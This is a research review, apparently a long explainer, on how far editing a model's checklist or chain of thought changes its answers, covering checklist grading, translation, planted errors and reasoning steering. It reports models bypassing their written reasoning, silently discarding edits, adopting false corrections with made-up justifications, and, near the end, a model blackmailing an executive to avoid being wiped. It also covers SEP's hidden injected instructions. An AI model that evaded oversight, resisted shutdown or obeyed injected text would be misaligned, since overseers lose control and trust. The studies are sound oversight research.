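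One RiceChem question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from silicon (3231, 4356 and 16091 kJ/mol). Students must explain why each removal takes more energy than the last, and why the fifth takes so much more. The checklist has eight items, and the grade is the number marked true.

For one good student answer, Qwen-3 8B marks seven checklist items true, as the reference checklist does, and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change one item from true to false, the one on whether the student correctly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy. With six items still marked true, the model gives a grade of 6.

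Another student's answer is weaker. The reference checklist has two true items, but the model marks four and gives a grade of 6. When the researchers put the reference checklist in place of the model's, the model writes 2. The correction works, even though the model's original grade did not follow from its own checklist. (Somov and colleagues describe that checklist as supporting a 6, but only four of its items are true.)

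### Scores before and after the edit

The paper's basic score, F_ID, is the share of problems on which the model's decision matches its own unedited structure. For N problems, with 1[…] counting 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

F_ID = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_OOD is the same share after the edit, when the structure is mᵢ∗ and the model's new decision is yᵢ∗. F_Strong requires a match both times:

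F_Strong = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ∗) = yᵢ∗]

The gap, Δ = F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of problems on which the model's answer agreed with its own structure but not with the edited one. A model with a large gap appears to base its decisions on the structure until someone edits the structure.

An overseer should care most about F_OOD. The weaker chemistry answer fails under F_Strong because the original grade of 6 did not match four true items, even though the overseer got the right grade. F_OOD resembles the first term in the definition of control but lacks the second, which is the chance of getting the chosen output without an edit. That chance is usually low for a counterfactual edit but may not be for a correction. A model can answer one checklist question wrongly and still reach the right verdict, in which case it gets credit for following a correction that did not change the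 verdict.

Somov and colleagues put the average gap at around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks. That range seems to leave out their largest model. Averages over all twelve come out slightly higher:

| Benchmark | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry grading) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
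| TabFact (tables) | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval (code) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On TabFact, the models' answers agreed with their own queries less than a third of the time. Agreement had little room to fall, so the small gap is not evidence of reliability. Llama-3.2 3B has a gap of zero because it scored zero throughout.

Individual models differ much more than these averages do. On chemistry grading, Qwen-3 32B drops from an F_ID of 0.85 to an F_Strong of 0.75, so the edit broke only about one in eight of the existing matches. On code, Qwen3-235B drops from 0.74 to 0.16, so the edit broke nearly four in five.

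In these results, editing came closest to succeeding in chemistry grading, where Qwen-3 32B followed 86% of all edits. Before the edits, it gave the right grade only 40% of the time but matched its own checklist 85% of the time, so at least 45% of its checklists must have contained an error. Even if every edit it ignored was a correction, it followed roughly two-thirds of the corrections. That could be useful to a teacher, though she would still have to check each grade.

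On code, the model can bypass the structure because the prompt contains the function and its input. In one example, the function adds 1 to x, stores the result as y and returns twice y. With x = 3, the record shows y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the record to y = 7, which implies an output of 14. A model that still answers 8 has ignored the edit but given the program's true output.

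In fact-checking, models can also reach a verdict without relying on the checklist. Eleven of them averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist and 61% when they had to fill one in first. The evidence for each question stays in the prompt, so a model can still check a flipped answer against it and find the error. In chemistry grading, by contrast, accuracy was about 27% with or without the checklist. The models had no good alternative to adding up the items, and the strongest of them mostly did so.

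Some of the lowest scores probably come from formatting. A program extracted the models' decisions by matching patterns in the text. Under one set of instructions, Qwen3-235B scored 0.00 accuracy on fact-checking, where guessing between the two possible verdicts would give about half, so it most likely wrote verdicts that the program could not extract. Its F_OOD of 0.12 on that benchmark under the ordinary instructions is therefore weak evidence that it ignored the edits. Formatting is less likely to explain its result on code, because it gave the right output 71% of the time before anyone edited the record.

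### Corrections work less well than disruptions

These scores combine both kinds of edit. When Somov and colleagues separated them, most models followed counterfactual edits away from a right answer more often than they followed corrections of a wrong one. The difference was largest on chemistry grading and tables, smaller on code, and least consistent on fact-checking.

This works against an overseer, who reads the reasoning to find and fix mistakes. The pooled figures will tend to overstate how often such fixes succeed. An overseer who changes a step that was already right may be more likely to spoil the answer than a careful overseer is to repair it by correcting a real mistake.

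Corrections may succeed less often for reasons other than the direction of the edit. They apply to problems that the model got wrong, which are probably harder on average, and they can change several items at once. The correction to the weaker chemistry answer changed two items, while the counterfactual edit to the good answer changed one. To isolate the effect of direction, researchers would have to make both kinds of edit to the same problems. In practice, though, overseers also correct reasoning on problems that are hard for the model, so they should expect the lower success rate.

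### Stronger instructions, training and an outside tool

Somov and colleagues tried three ways of getting models to follow the edited structure. The ordinary prompt does not mention that the structure might be edited, so a model could reasonably take a contradiction for a mistake. They therefore added a warning that the structure might have been altered and told the model to trust the structure over the original context. A more forceful version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that it would be judged only on compliance.

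Across the twelve models, the forceful version raised the average F_Strong by about 3 points on chemistry grading and 6 on fact-checking, but some models changed much more, in both directions. On fact-checking, Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75, while Qwen-3 8B fell from 0.31 to 0.21. On chemistry grading, Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63, but Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.27 to 0.17. The researchers conclude that stronger instructions don't reliably help. A developer with one of the larger models might still find them worth trying, if they test the result on their own task.

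The second remedy was training. For each edited structure, the researchers paired a response that followed the edit with a "stubborn" one that kept the original decision. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs to make the first response more probable relative to the second. This raised the F_Strong of Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading. On fact-checking, the same model's F_Strong went from 0.31 to 0.29, even though its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its agreement with its own checklist from 0.72 to 0.93. An overseer who judged the model by its ordinary behaviour would have wrongly expected it to become more responsive to edits.

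Llama-3.1 8B gained 12 points on code, from 0.22 to 0.34, but its results varied by about 14 points between training runs. In this kind of training, the preferred response follows the edit whether or not the edit is true, so if the training fully succeeds, the model will also follow an overseer's mistakes.

The third remedy worked far better. The model still writes the structure, but an outside program applies the rule. In chemistry grading, for instance, the model calls a scoring function with a list of true and false values, and the function returns the grade. Across the eight models tested, the gap fell below 0.03 in most cases. The main exceptions were small models on chemistry grading. The gap there was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, apparently because they had trouble writing the list correctly.

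The size of the improvement on fact-checking is uncertain because the paper reports conflicting figures for the gap before the tool is used. For Qwen-3 8B, the gap is 0.63 in the discussion of this experiment but 0.41 in the main results. For Qwen-3 1.7B, the figures are 0.62 and 0.17.

A more basic difficulty is that once the tool applies the rule, the tool makes the decision, and the score measures whether the model copies the edited checklist into the function call. This setup gives an overseer control over the system's output, which may be all that a school or hospital wants, but it does not show that the model has started to base its judgments on the structure. An engineer could also remove the copying errors by sending the edited checklist straight to the scoring function and leaving the model out of the last step.

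Average accuracy also fell when the tool replaced the ordinary setup, from 0.59 to 0.50 on fact-checking, from 0.49 to 0.28 on tables and from 0.40 to 0.30 on code. It rose by only one percentage point on chemistry grading. Falcon-3 7B was an extreme case, judging 86% of the table statements correctly with no query, 56% when it wrote a query first, and 20% when a program ran the query. A model that can bypass its own structure can also recover from errors in it, and the tool prevents this. The overseer then has to find every error that matters, because no later step will correct the ones they miss.

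### Too hard to compute, or bypassed?

The tool experiment was meant to explain the gap, for which the paper gives two explanations. Its general discussion and conclusion describe the gap as mostly computational, meaning that models fail to follow an edited structure because they have difficulty applying the rule themselves. Its discussion of code attributes the gap to "active bypass", in which capable models work out the answer from the function and ignore the record.

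The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the tool removes both the need to apply the rule and the opportunity to bypass it. However, in the Qwen family, the gap on code grows from 0.13 in the smallest model to 0.58 in the largest. If difficulty alone caused the gap, it should shrink as models grow, since larger models are better at this kind of step. A model that can trace whole programs should be able to double 7 easily. Bypass is therefore the better explanation for strong models on code.

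Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for small models' failures on chemistry grading. Qwen-3 1.7B's grades matched its own checklist only 44% of the time, before any edits. Fact-checking may involve a third problem, which is misunderstanding the rule. The chemistry instructions define the grade as the number of true items, but the fact-checking instructions require only that the verdict be based on the checklist, so the model has to infer the exact rule from the worked examples in its prompt. The tool would also fix any failures caused by this misunderstanding.

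When the answer does not follow the corrected reasoning, the overseer's remedy depends on the cause. If the model cannot do the sum, a calculator or a better model will help. But a better model may make the problem worse if it no longer needs the structure to reach an answer.

These experiments used open models, and Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. The structures were short and had reference versions to correct them against. A reasoning model that writes thousands of words before answering may respond differently, and its answer could depend more on free-form text than these models' answers did on the structures. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues conclude in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models work out the answers to multi-step arithmetic problems as they write, rather than beforehand. Editing a step is therefore more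 likely to change the answer on such problems, but many tasks that people would like to oversee are less orderly than arithmetic.

### Repairing the reasoning behind a translation

Translation is one of them. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and a wrong word choice in the reasoning may or may not reach the final text. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) looked for such errors in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, as they translated from English into seven languages. In one case, Qwen3-8B's reasoning translated a chick's "down" as *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón* (down feathers), and the wrong word appeared in the final translation.

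Bao and Carpuat used another language model, GPT-5.2, to check the reasoning behind 100 translations per language for errors. They ran the check five times on each reasoning text and kept the errors flagged at least three times. About 73% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts and 80% of Ministral's contained at least one of these errors. They then changed the reasoning, gave it back to the model that produced it and checked whether the flagged error was gone from the new translation.

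The corrections to the reasoning varied in strength. The weakest added a warning before the faulty sentence that it should be checked against the source. Others deleted the sentence, or kept the reasoning and added a note explaining the error. A stronger correction deleted the sentence and had the model rewrite its reasoning from that point on. The strongest replaced all of the reasoning with new reasoning that the model had written while looking at a reference translation. The table shows the share of flagged errors that each correction resolved.

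| Change to the reasoning | Qwen3-8B, Spanish | Qwen3-8B, Urdu | Ministral, Spanish | Ministral, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | 0.0% | 0.5% | 54.5% | 20.0% |
| Delete the sentence | 6.1% | 0.3% | 61.4% | 41.4% |
| Add a note explaining the error | 20.7% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 32.4% |
| Delete it and rewrite what follows | 51.2% | 0.3% | 70.3% | 47.1% |
| Replace all the reasoning | 81.7% | 0.3% | 87.1% | 35.2% |

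The explanatory note comes closest to what an overseer would write. For Qwen3-8B, it fixed between a fifth and a third of the errors in Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and almost none in Urdu or Cantonese. A warning or deletion fixed no more than 7% in any language. Qwen3-8B's reasoning averaged 39 sentences per translation, so deleting one leaves many others that may repeat or depend on the same mistake. Ministral wrote about half as much, which may partly explain why small changes seemed to have more effect.

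Some of Ministral's apparent success probably comes from giving the model a second attempt rather than from correcting its reasoning. Bao and Carpuat fed most of the edited reasoning back as part of a new prompt, with the model's thinking mode switched off, and that change alone could alter the translation. It's hard to see why a mere warning should otherwise repair more than half of Ministral's Spanish errors. Their results include no baseline showing how many errors disappear when the model receives its old reasoning unedited.

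Fixing the flagged error could make the translation worse overall. When Ministral rewrote the rest of its reasoning, the error was gone, but the model's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell by 0.07 to 0.20 depending on the language. An overseer who checked only the corrected word would have missed the decline.

Some of the flagged errors were not real errors. Bilingual annotators checked GPT-5.2's flags on 30 of Qwen3-8B's translations into Urdu and 30 into Spanish. They confirmed 93% of the flags for Urdu but only half for Spanish, where they found no major error in 24 of the 30 translations. GPT-5.2 had often flagged a reasonable word choice or applied a grammatical rule too strictly. If half of an overseer's corrections address harmless sentences, a low success rate partly reflects bad corrections.

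This explanation does not apply to Urdu, where the flagged errors were real and 28 of the 30 translations had major faults. But the annotators found that only 41% of the confirmed Urdu errors showed up in the translation, compared with 84% for Spanish, so a repair often had nothing in the output to change. The near-zero figures for Urdu may also be misleading. Replacing all of Qwen3-8B's reasoning resolved just 1 of 399 flagged Urdu errors, but it clearly affected the translation, raising the COMET score by 0.107, more than any other change to that model's reasoning in any language.

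### Editing the reasoning and starting again

The most favourable results for human editing come from *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Users revise a model's reasoning as they would a shared document, and the method then turns the revised version into a new prompt instead of leaving the edit in place.

One of their examples is a physics problem about two connected objects weighing 10 N and 6 N. The model assumed that they would be in balance, found two different values for the tension in the string, and averaged them to 8 N. The user deleted the faulty part and wrote that the heavier object pulls the lighter one along, so they share the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 N is divided between them according to mass. From there the model solved the problem. (The lighter object's share is 1.5 N, which makes the tension 7.5 N.)

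After the user edited the reasoning, a program compared the two versions and sorted the text into parts before, inside and after the edit. It trimmed filler from the earlier part and masked its numbers, put emphasis marks around the user's words, and removed most of what came after them. Another language model then rewrote the result more briefly, replacing the user's "4 N" with a general description of the net force. The model being corrected received the original question and this rewritten text, and reasoned from the beginning to produce its new answer.

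Zhou and colleagues added these steps because, in preliminary tests, a model tended to repeat its mistakes when the edited text was too similar to its earlier attempt. On a set of Chinese exam questions with images, leaving out the text processing lowered the correction rate by about 23%, and leaving out the rewriting lowered it by about 18%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the system presents the edit. In the causal diagram, the overseer's correction now reaches the model through the prompt (X), and the model writes new reasoning (M) in response.

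The baseline is ordinary dialogue, in which the user describes the error in a follow-up message. On 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, the model answered 54.2% correctly at the first attempt. One round of dialogue raised this to 65.2%, correcting about 24% of the failed problems, while one round of editing the reasoning raised it to 74.9%, correcting about 45%. After four rounds, accuracy was 80.4% with dialogue and 86.7% with editing. Editing also helped GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, raising the share of successful corrections by 11 to 13 percentage points over dialogue.

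Editing seems to be a better way than dialogue to tell these models about a mistake, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the content of the edit. In a separate comparison, all methods began with 81.6% of answers correct. Deep Interaction reached 91.8% in the next round. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own work without outside help, reached 88.7%, so most of the gain was available without an overseer.

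A check on the rewriting step suggests the same thing. In 79 of 617 cases, the rewritten text contained something the user's version did not support. The model still made the targeted correction in 70% of those cases, compared with 89% when the rewriting was accurate.

The editor was also unusually well informed. Human testers worked through 400 problems at the start, but in the large experiments a language model that could see the reference solution played the user. It could leak parts of the answer, and unlike an ordinary overseer, it knew which step was wrong. In a trial on 200 of the hardest problems, university students solved 172 after four rounds, compared with 150 for the simulated user. Zhou and colleagues say the method suits people who understand the task well enough to find the error.

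They also warn that a model which follows corrections closely will follow wrong ones and make up a justification for them. Their appendix includes an example, in which a model and the simulated user discuss graphs of voltage against current for two power sources. The model correctly wrote that a steeper line means a higher internal resistance, but it chose the wrong option, apparently because it had misread which line was steeper. The simulated user incorrectly told it that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model adopted this false rule, left its misreading of the graph alone, and arrived at the expected answer.

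## Why do models ignore or undo changes to their reasoning?

When an edit to a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the model may have contradicted the new text, ignored it without comment, or switched to another method. It may also never have needed the edited step, for instance because it took the answer straight from the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that insert an error into sound reasoning and check whether the model still answers correctly. A correct answer despite the error is good for ordinary users, but it gives overseers reason to worry, because a model that discards a planted error might also discard a good correction.

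### Doubt and rechecking

In the largest of these experiments, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 1,157 mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had already solved. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed it in one of seven ways. The model then continued from there eight times, and it counted as having recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

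Recovery was near-perfect in most cases, and better in larger models. When the disturbance came 30% of the way through the reasoning, QwQ-32B recovered on 99% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94%, and the smallest model on 65%. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

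These figures are high partly because even the 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve all the problems, so they were easy for a model twenty times its size. Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's disturbed reasoning. Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the reasoning, and much less on which model had started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it took over from the smallest model, but the smallest model recovered on only 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B.

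Models often begin by expressing doubt when they continue from disturbed reasoning. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem and set up the equation correctly. To measure how common such doubt was, the researchers had a language model label the 20 sentences after each disturbance. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning express doubt. The share jumped right after a disturbance, especially after noise or errors, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

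Rechecking makes the reasoning longer. When researchers replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, the reasoning grew by 218% to 239% on average, depending on where the paragraph went. Two models account for much of that average, so the table gives the median of the nine models. One of the two, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its extra length was not a response to errors. The table's last column shows how much the average recovery rate rose in a separate test on the logic problems, in which the researchers added the word "Wait" after an early disturbance.

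| Disturbance | Median change in length | Gain from adding "Wait" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | +6% | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% | 3.0 |
| Random characters mixed into a step | +18% | 2.2 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | 3.2 |
| Wrong step | +16% | 0.9 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 |
| Opening of reasoning on another topic | +35% | 20.5 |

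A single wrong step is the closest of these to an overseer's edit, and most models dealt with it cheaply.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other disturbance, although it was meant to be harmless because it changed only the wording. It also removed most of the hedging. Sentences expressing doubt made up about 7% of the paraphrased text and about 8% of what the models wrote afterwards. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to how models recover from disturbances, and that models lose it when their reasoning is paraphrased.

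Part of the drop may also have occurred because the model had to continue from far more unfamiliar text. The paraphrase replaced everything it had written so far, whereas the other disturbances affected one step. Adding "Wait" to restore some doubt recovered only three points on the logic problems. Adding it after a wrong step gained less than one point, although there was little room for improvement. Reasoning that ended in a right answer contained only slightly more doubt than reasoning that failed.

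*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting expressions of uncertainty into the reasoning of four open models steered them away from wrong paths. Even when the models had the location of the error, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. An overseer who inserts "this looks wrong" may therefore get a model to abandon a bad line of reasoning but not to find a good one.

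### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Models often recover from a changed step without saying so. When Jia and Mu altered a step in Gemma 2 9B's solutions to grade-school maths problems, 94.5% of the continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and 1.6% pointed it out. The size of the error made little difference. Adding one to a number misled the model about as often as doubling it and adding three.

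Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a case in which an error persists throughout the reasoning and disappears only in the answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a passage containing the sum 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there, calculated that ten eggs were left, and concluded that Janet makes $20. After its reasoning ended, it wrote an answer in which 3 + 4 = 7, nine eggs are left, and she makes $18.

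On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models in the study combined wrong reasoning with a right answer in 55% to 77% of runs and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% of runs and silently in another 20%.

Memorised answers to a public benchmark are not the main explanation for silent recovery. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names and numbers, and silent recovery rates were still 49% to 72%.

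Alternatively, the model may ignore its reasoning and solve the original question directly. To test this, the researchers hid the question, so the model had only the corrupted reasoning to work from.

| Model | Silent recovery, question visible | Silent recovery, question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 55.1% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 77.4% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 74.0% | 66.8% |

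The models often recovered without seeing the question, so rereading it can't explain most of the effect. Phan and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors. But the corrupted reasoning still contains most of the problem. In it, Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four, and later steps subtract from 16 and multiply by $2. A model can redo the sum from those numbers without detecting an error, so the experiment doesn't show whether it notices the mistake or just calculates again.

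In either case, the written reasoning still affects the answer, because the question is hidden and the model can only get the numbers from the reasoning. The model uses the facts restated there but discards the conclusion. An overseer who changed only the conclusion could expect the model to discard that change too.

There is some evidence that models recover from errors through a distinct internal process. Using the same kind of averaging as Cox and colleagues, the researchers found a direction in activation space that distinguishes between answers that recovered from a planted error and answers that followed correct reasoning. Shifting Qwen3-4B's activations along this direction raised its accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to just above 50%. The same adjustment made models slightly better or worse at finding errors in solutions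 they were given to check, so its effect is not specific to the planted passages.

Jia and Mu had less success with a similar method. They could predict fairly well from Gemma's activations whether it would bypass an altered step, correct it or follow it, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction did not change the outcome in any of 726 bypass cases. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and intervened at different stages, but nobody has yet found a general intervention that makes a model stick to its written reasoning.

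### Backtracking and steps the answer never used

Long reasoning contains many false starts. A model may try one method, abandon it and solve the problem another way. Editing the abandoned method then has no effect on the answer.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how steps depend on one another in 1,260 pieces of reasoning from five models. They divided each text into short steps and used language models to link every step to the earlier ones it draws on. Following the links back from the final answer shows which steps the argument depends on. They traced wrong steps in competition mathematics and graduate-level science this way, and sorted those steps by what became of them.

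Averaged over models and subjects, 79.6% of wrong steps in the three reasoning models had no link to the final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. The share with no link ranged from 64% for GPT-OSS-120B in mathematics to 89% for DeepSeek-R1. It was only 34% to 39% for Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model. But reasoning training is not the only factor, because the share for DeepSeek-V3, also an ordinary model, was 29% in science and 90% in mathematics.

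The researchers then read 30 of the unused wrong steps to find out why the models had dropped them.

| What happened to the wrong step | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| The model backtracked to another strategy | 40.0% |
| The model checked the step and corrected it soon afterwards | 33.3% |
| The step depended on an assumption that the model later rejected | 10.0% |
| The step was irrelevant to the problem | 6.7% |
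| The answer did use the step, but the annotation missed the link | 10.0% |

With so few cases, 40.0% is twelve steps and 33.3% is ten, so the order of the two main causes is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues use the term "local verification" for correcting a step soon after writing it. In one chemistry problem, a model adds up part of a molecule's weight as 16 + 13, stops, and replaces this with 16 + 29 = 45 before answering. Such checks occurred about 19 times per piece of reasoning, compared with about six checks of a finished answer.

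Local verification also affects correct steps. The steps that models went on to contradict or correct were rated right 64% of the time, and their replacements 84% of the time. These figures imply that both steps were rated right in at least 48% of pairs, but two steps that really contradict each other can't both be right. Either many of the pairs did not truly conflict or the ratings were too generous, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a model would reject a true statement, such as an overseer's correction.

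The links also show how a reader would follow the argument, which may differ from how steps influence each other inside the network. Lee and colleagues hid individual steps from the network to measure their effect on later ones. The measured effects matched the links hardly better than a rule that picks the nearest steps did. A wrong step that the argument never uses could therefore still influence what the model writes.

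An overseer who corrects the first mistake they see will probably correct something the answer doesn't rely on. It is easier to see which steps matter once the reasoning is complete. An overseer who intervenes earlier has to guess whether the model will continue the same line of reasoning, and the model can write a deleted sentence again.

### Would a model reject a true correction?

These experiments all planted errors in correct reasoning or in problems the model could usually solve. An overseer would instead correct a false step on a problem the model was getting wrong. The experiments can't show whether a model would keep such a correction, because two different tendencies would produce the same results. A model might return to the answer it would have given anyway, or it might check new text and keep what is true. Either tendency would undo a planted error, but only the first would also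 undo a correction.

One of the disturbances in the table is more like an overseer's edit. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step from another model, doubt rose only slightly. In their example, the model wrote "Wait", tried the step on the number 23, found that it worked and carried on. Unfamiliar text can evidently pass the model's check. But this step agreed with everything the model had written, so the model could accept it without abandoning any earlier reasoning.

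Models are much worse at correcting their own mistakes than planted ones. Phan and colleagues found that at most 1.9% of undisturbed runs on grade-school problems combined wrong reasoning with a right answer, partly because the models seldom reasoned wrongly. Their figures still imply that only 5% to 11% of runs with wrong reasoning ended in a right answer, far below the rates for planted errors. These models would hardly ever make a planted slip like 3 + 4 = 6 themselves, and they know how to do the rest of the problem. When a model's own reasoning goes wrong, it often has no better answer to return to.

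*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on planted errors did not teach them to correct their own, even when the planted errors were broad enough to cover the plausible mistakes. A model's robustness to planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when it makes a real one, which is when an overseer would want to step in.

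Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, tested true corrections as part of a method for training models. They took 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model compared one of its failed attempts with a reference solution, looked for the first wrong step, and wrote a replacement. The researchers discarded replacements that contained the final answer. For the rest, they deleted the wrong step and everything after it, inserted the replacement, and let the model continue.

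| What the model continued from | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Its own wrong step | 0.07% | 29 of 334 |
| The point just before the wrong step | 0.07% | 31 of 334 |
| A correction written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 of 334 |
| A correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 of 334 |
| A correction by a 30-billion-parameter model with the solution | 2.87% | 101 of 334 |

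Continuing from a correction succeeded about 21 times as often as continuing from the point just before the mistake, so the content of the correction affected the answer at least some of the time. But more than 98% of continuations from a correction still failed, so control over getting the right answer, as defined earlier, is only about 0.015.

Yang and colleagues counted only final answers, so their results don't show how many failures came from the model undoing the correction. On problems this hard, the model could easily have kept the corrected step and made a new mistake later. Some of the corrections may also have been wrong. The gain from corrections depended heavily on who wrote them, and most of it disappeared when they were written without the reference solution.

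Models may still resist true corrections to some extent, since corrections also did worse than counterfactual edits in the checklist and table tasks, where the model had only one decision left to make. To separate resistance from difficulty, researchers would need problems that a model gets right perhaps half the time. They could correct a real mistake in a failed attempt and check whether the model uses, disputes or ignores the correction in the next few sentences.

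## Which ways of steering the reasoning change what a model does?

Overseers can change a model's reasoning without waiting for a wrong step. They can add guidance before the model starts to think, have it redo its reasoning from a chosen point until it takes a better direction, or train it to mark points where a monitor could step in. Researchers have tried all three, mostly to influence conduct, such as whether the model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or blackmails someone.

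### Guidance at the start of the reasoning

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes the simplest method. A program checks the text as the model writes it, and when the latest words match a trigger string, it adds a prepared sentence worded as the model's own thought. The model then continues from there. The trigger can be the marker that opens or closes the reasoning, or a transition word such as "wait". If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the added sentence is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas".

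The researchers compared this with putting a reminder in the prompt. One test, IFEval, has about 500 requests with instructions that a program can check. Another, SEP, hides an unrelated instruction in the data the model is working on, and the model should ignore that instruction. The table shows success rates with the sentence at the start of the reasoning. The R1 models are smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

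| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Reminder in prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| IFEval | QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| IFEval | R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| SEP | R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 50.2 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| SEP | QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 43.4 |
| SEP | R1-Llama-70B | 34.2 | 52.8 | 50.4 | 65.8 |

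On IFEval, a reminder in the prompt produces most of the gain, and for R1-Llama-70B it works better than the sentence in the reasoning. On SEP, using both methods works better than using either alone, but R1-Qwen-32B still followed a third of the hidden instructions when both were used.

The effect on safety was larger. XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. With a plain prompt, the distilled R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. When researchers started the reasoning with a sentence in which the model calls itself a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, refusals rose by more than 40 percentage points, which amounts to control of at least 0.4 over whether the model refuses. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models answered almost as many harmless requests as before, but the 7-billion-parameter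 model answered noticeably fewer.

A longer sentence also called for checking how dangerous the request was. It raised refusals by roughly another 10 points but lowered the share of harmless requests answered by more than 10 points. Models that were safer to begin with gained less. The short sentence added only 3 to 5 points for a version of R1-Qwen-32B with extra safety training.

The sentence worked best at the start of the reasoning. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, moving it to the middle or the end lowered refusals by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer the model has followed it. They also found that, while reasoning, the model attends mostly to the reasoning itself and little to the prompt, which could explain why guidance has more effect in the reasoning than in the prompt. Attention patterns are weak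 evidence of what causes an output, though.

At the start of the reasoning, there is nothing to monitor yet. The program adds the same sentence to every run, so the method works like an extra line of the prompt in a more effective position. An overseer who reads the reasoning and steps in when something looks wrong can only add the sentence later, where it had less effect.

### Which sentences make a difference?

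An overseer who steps in later needs to know which sentences the outcome depends on. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single piece of reasoning can't show this, because the same prompt could have led to many others. They use resampling, which means they keep the text up to a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest 100 times, and compare the outcomes.

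In the main scenario Macar and colleagues tested, the model is named Alex and handles email for a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that he is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown. It also labeled each sentence of the reasoning by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

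To score a sentence, they use a measure called counterfactual importance, from *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

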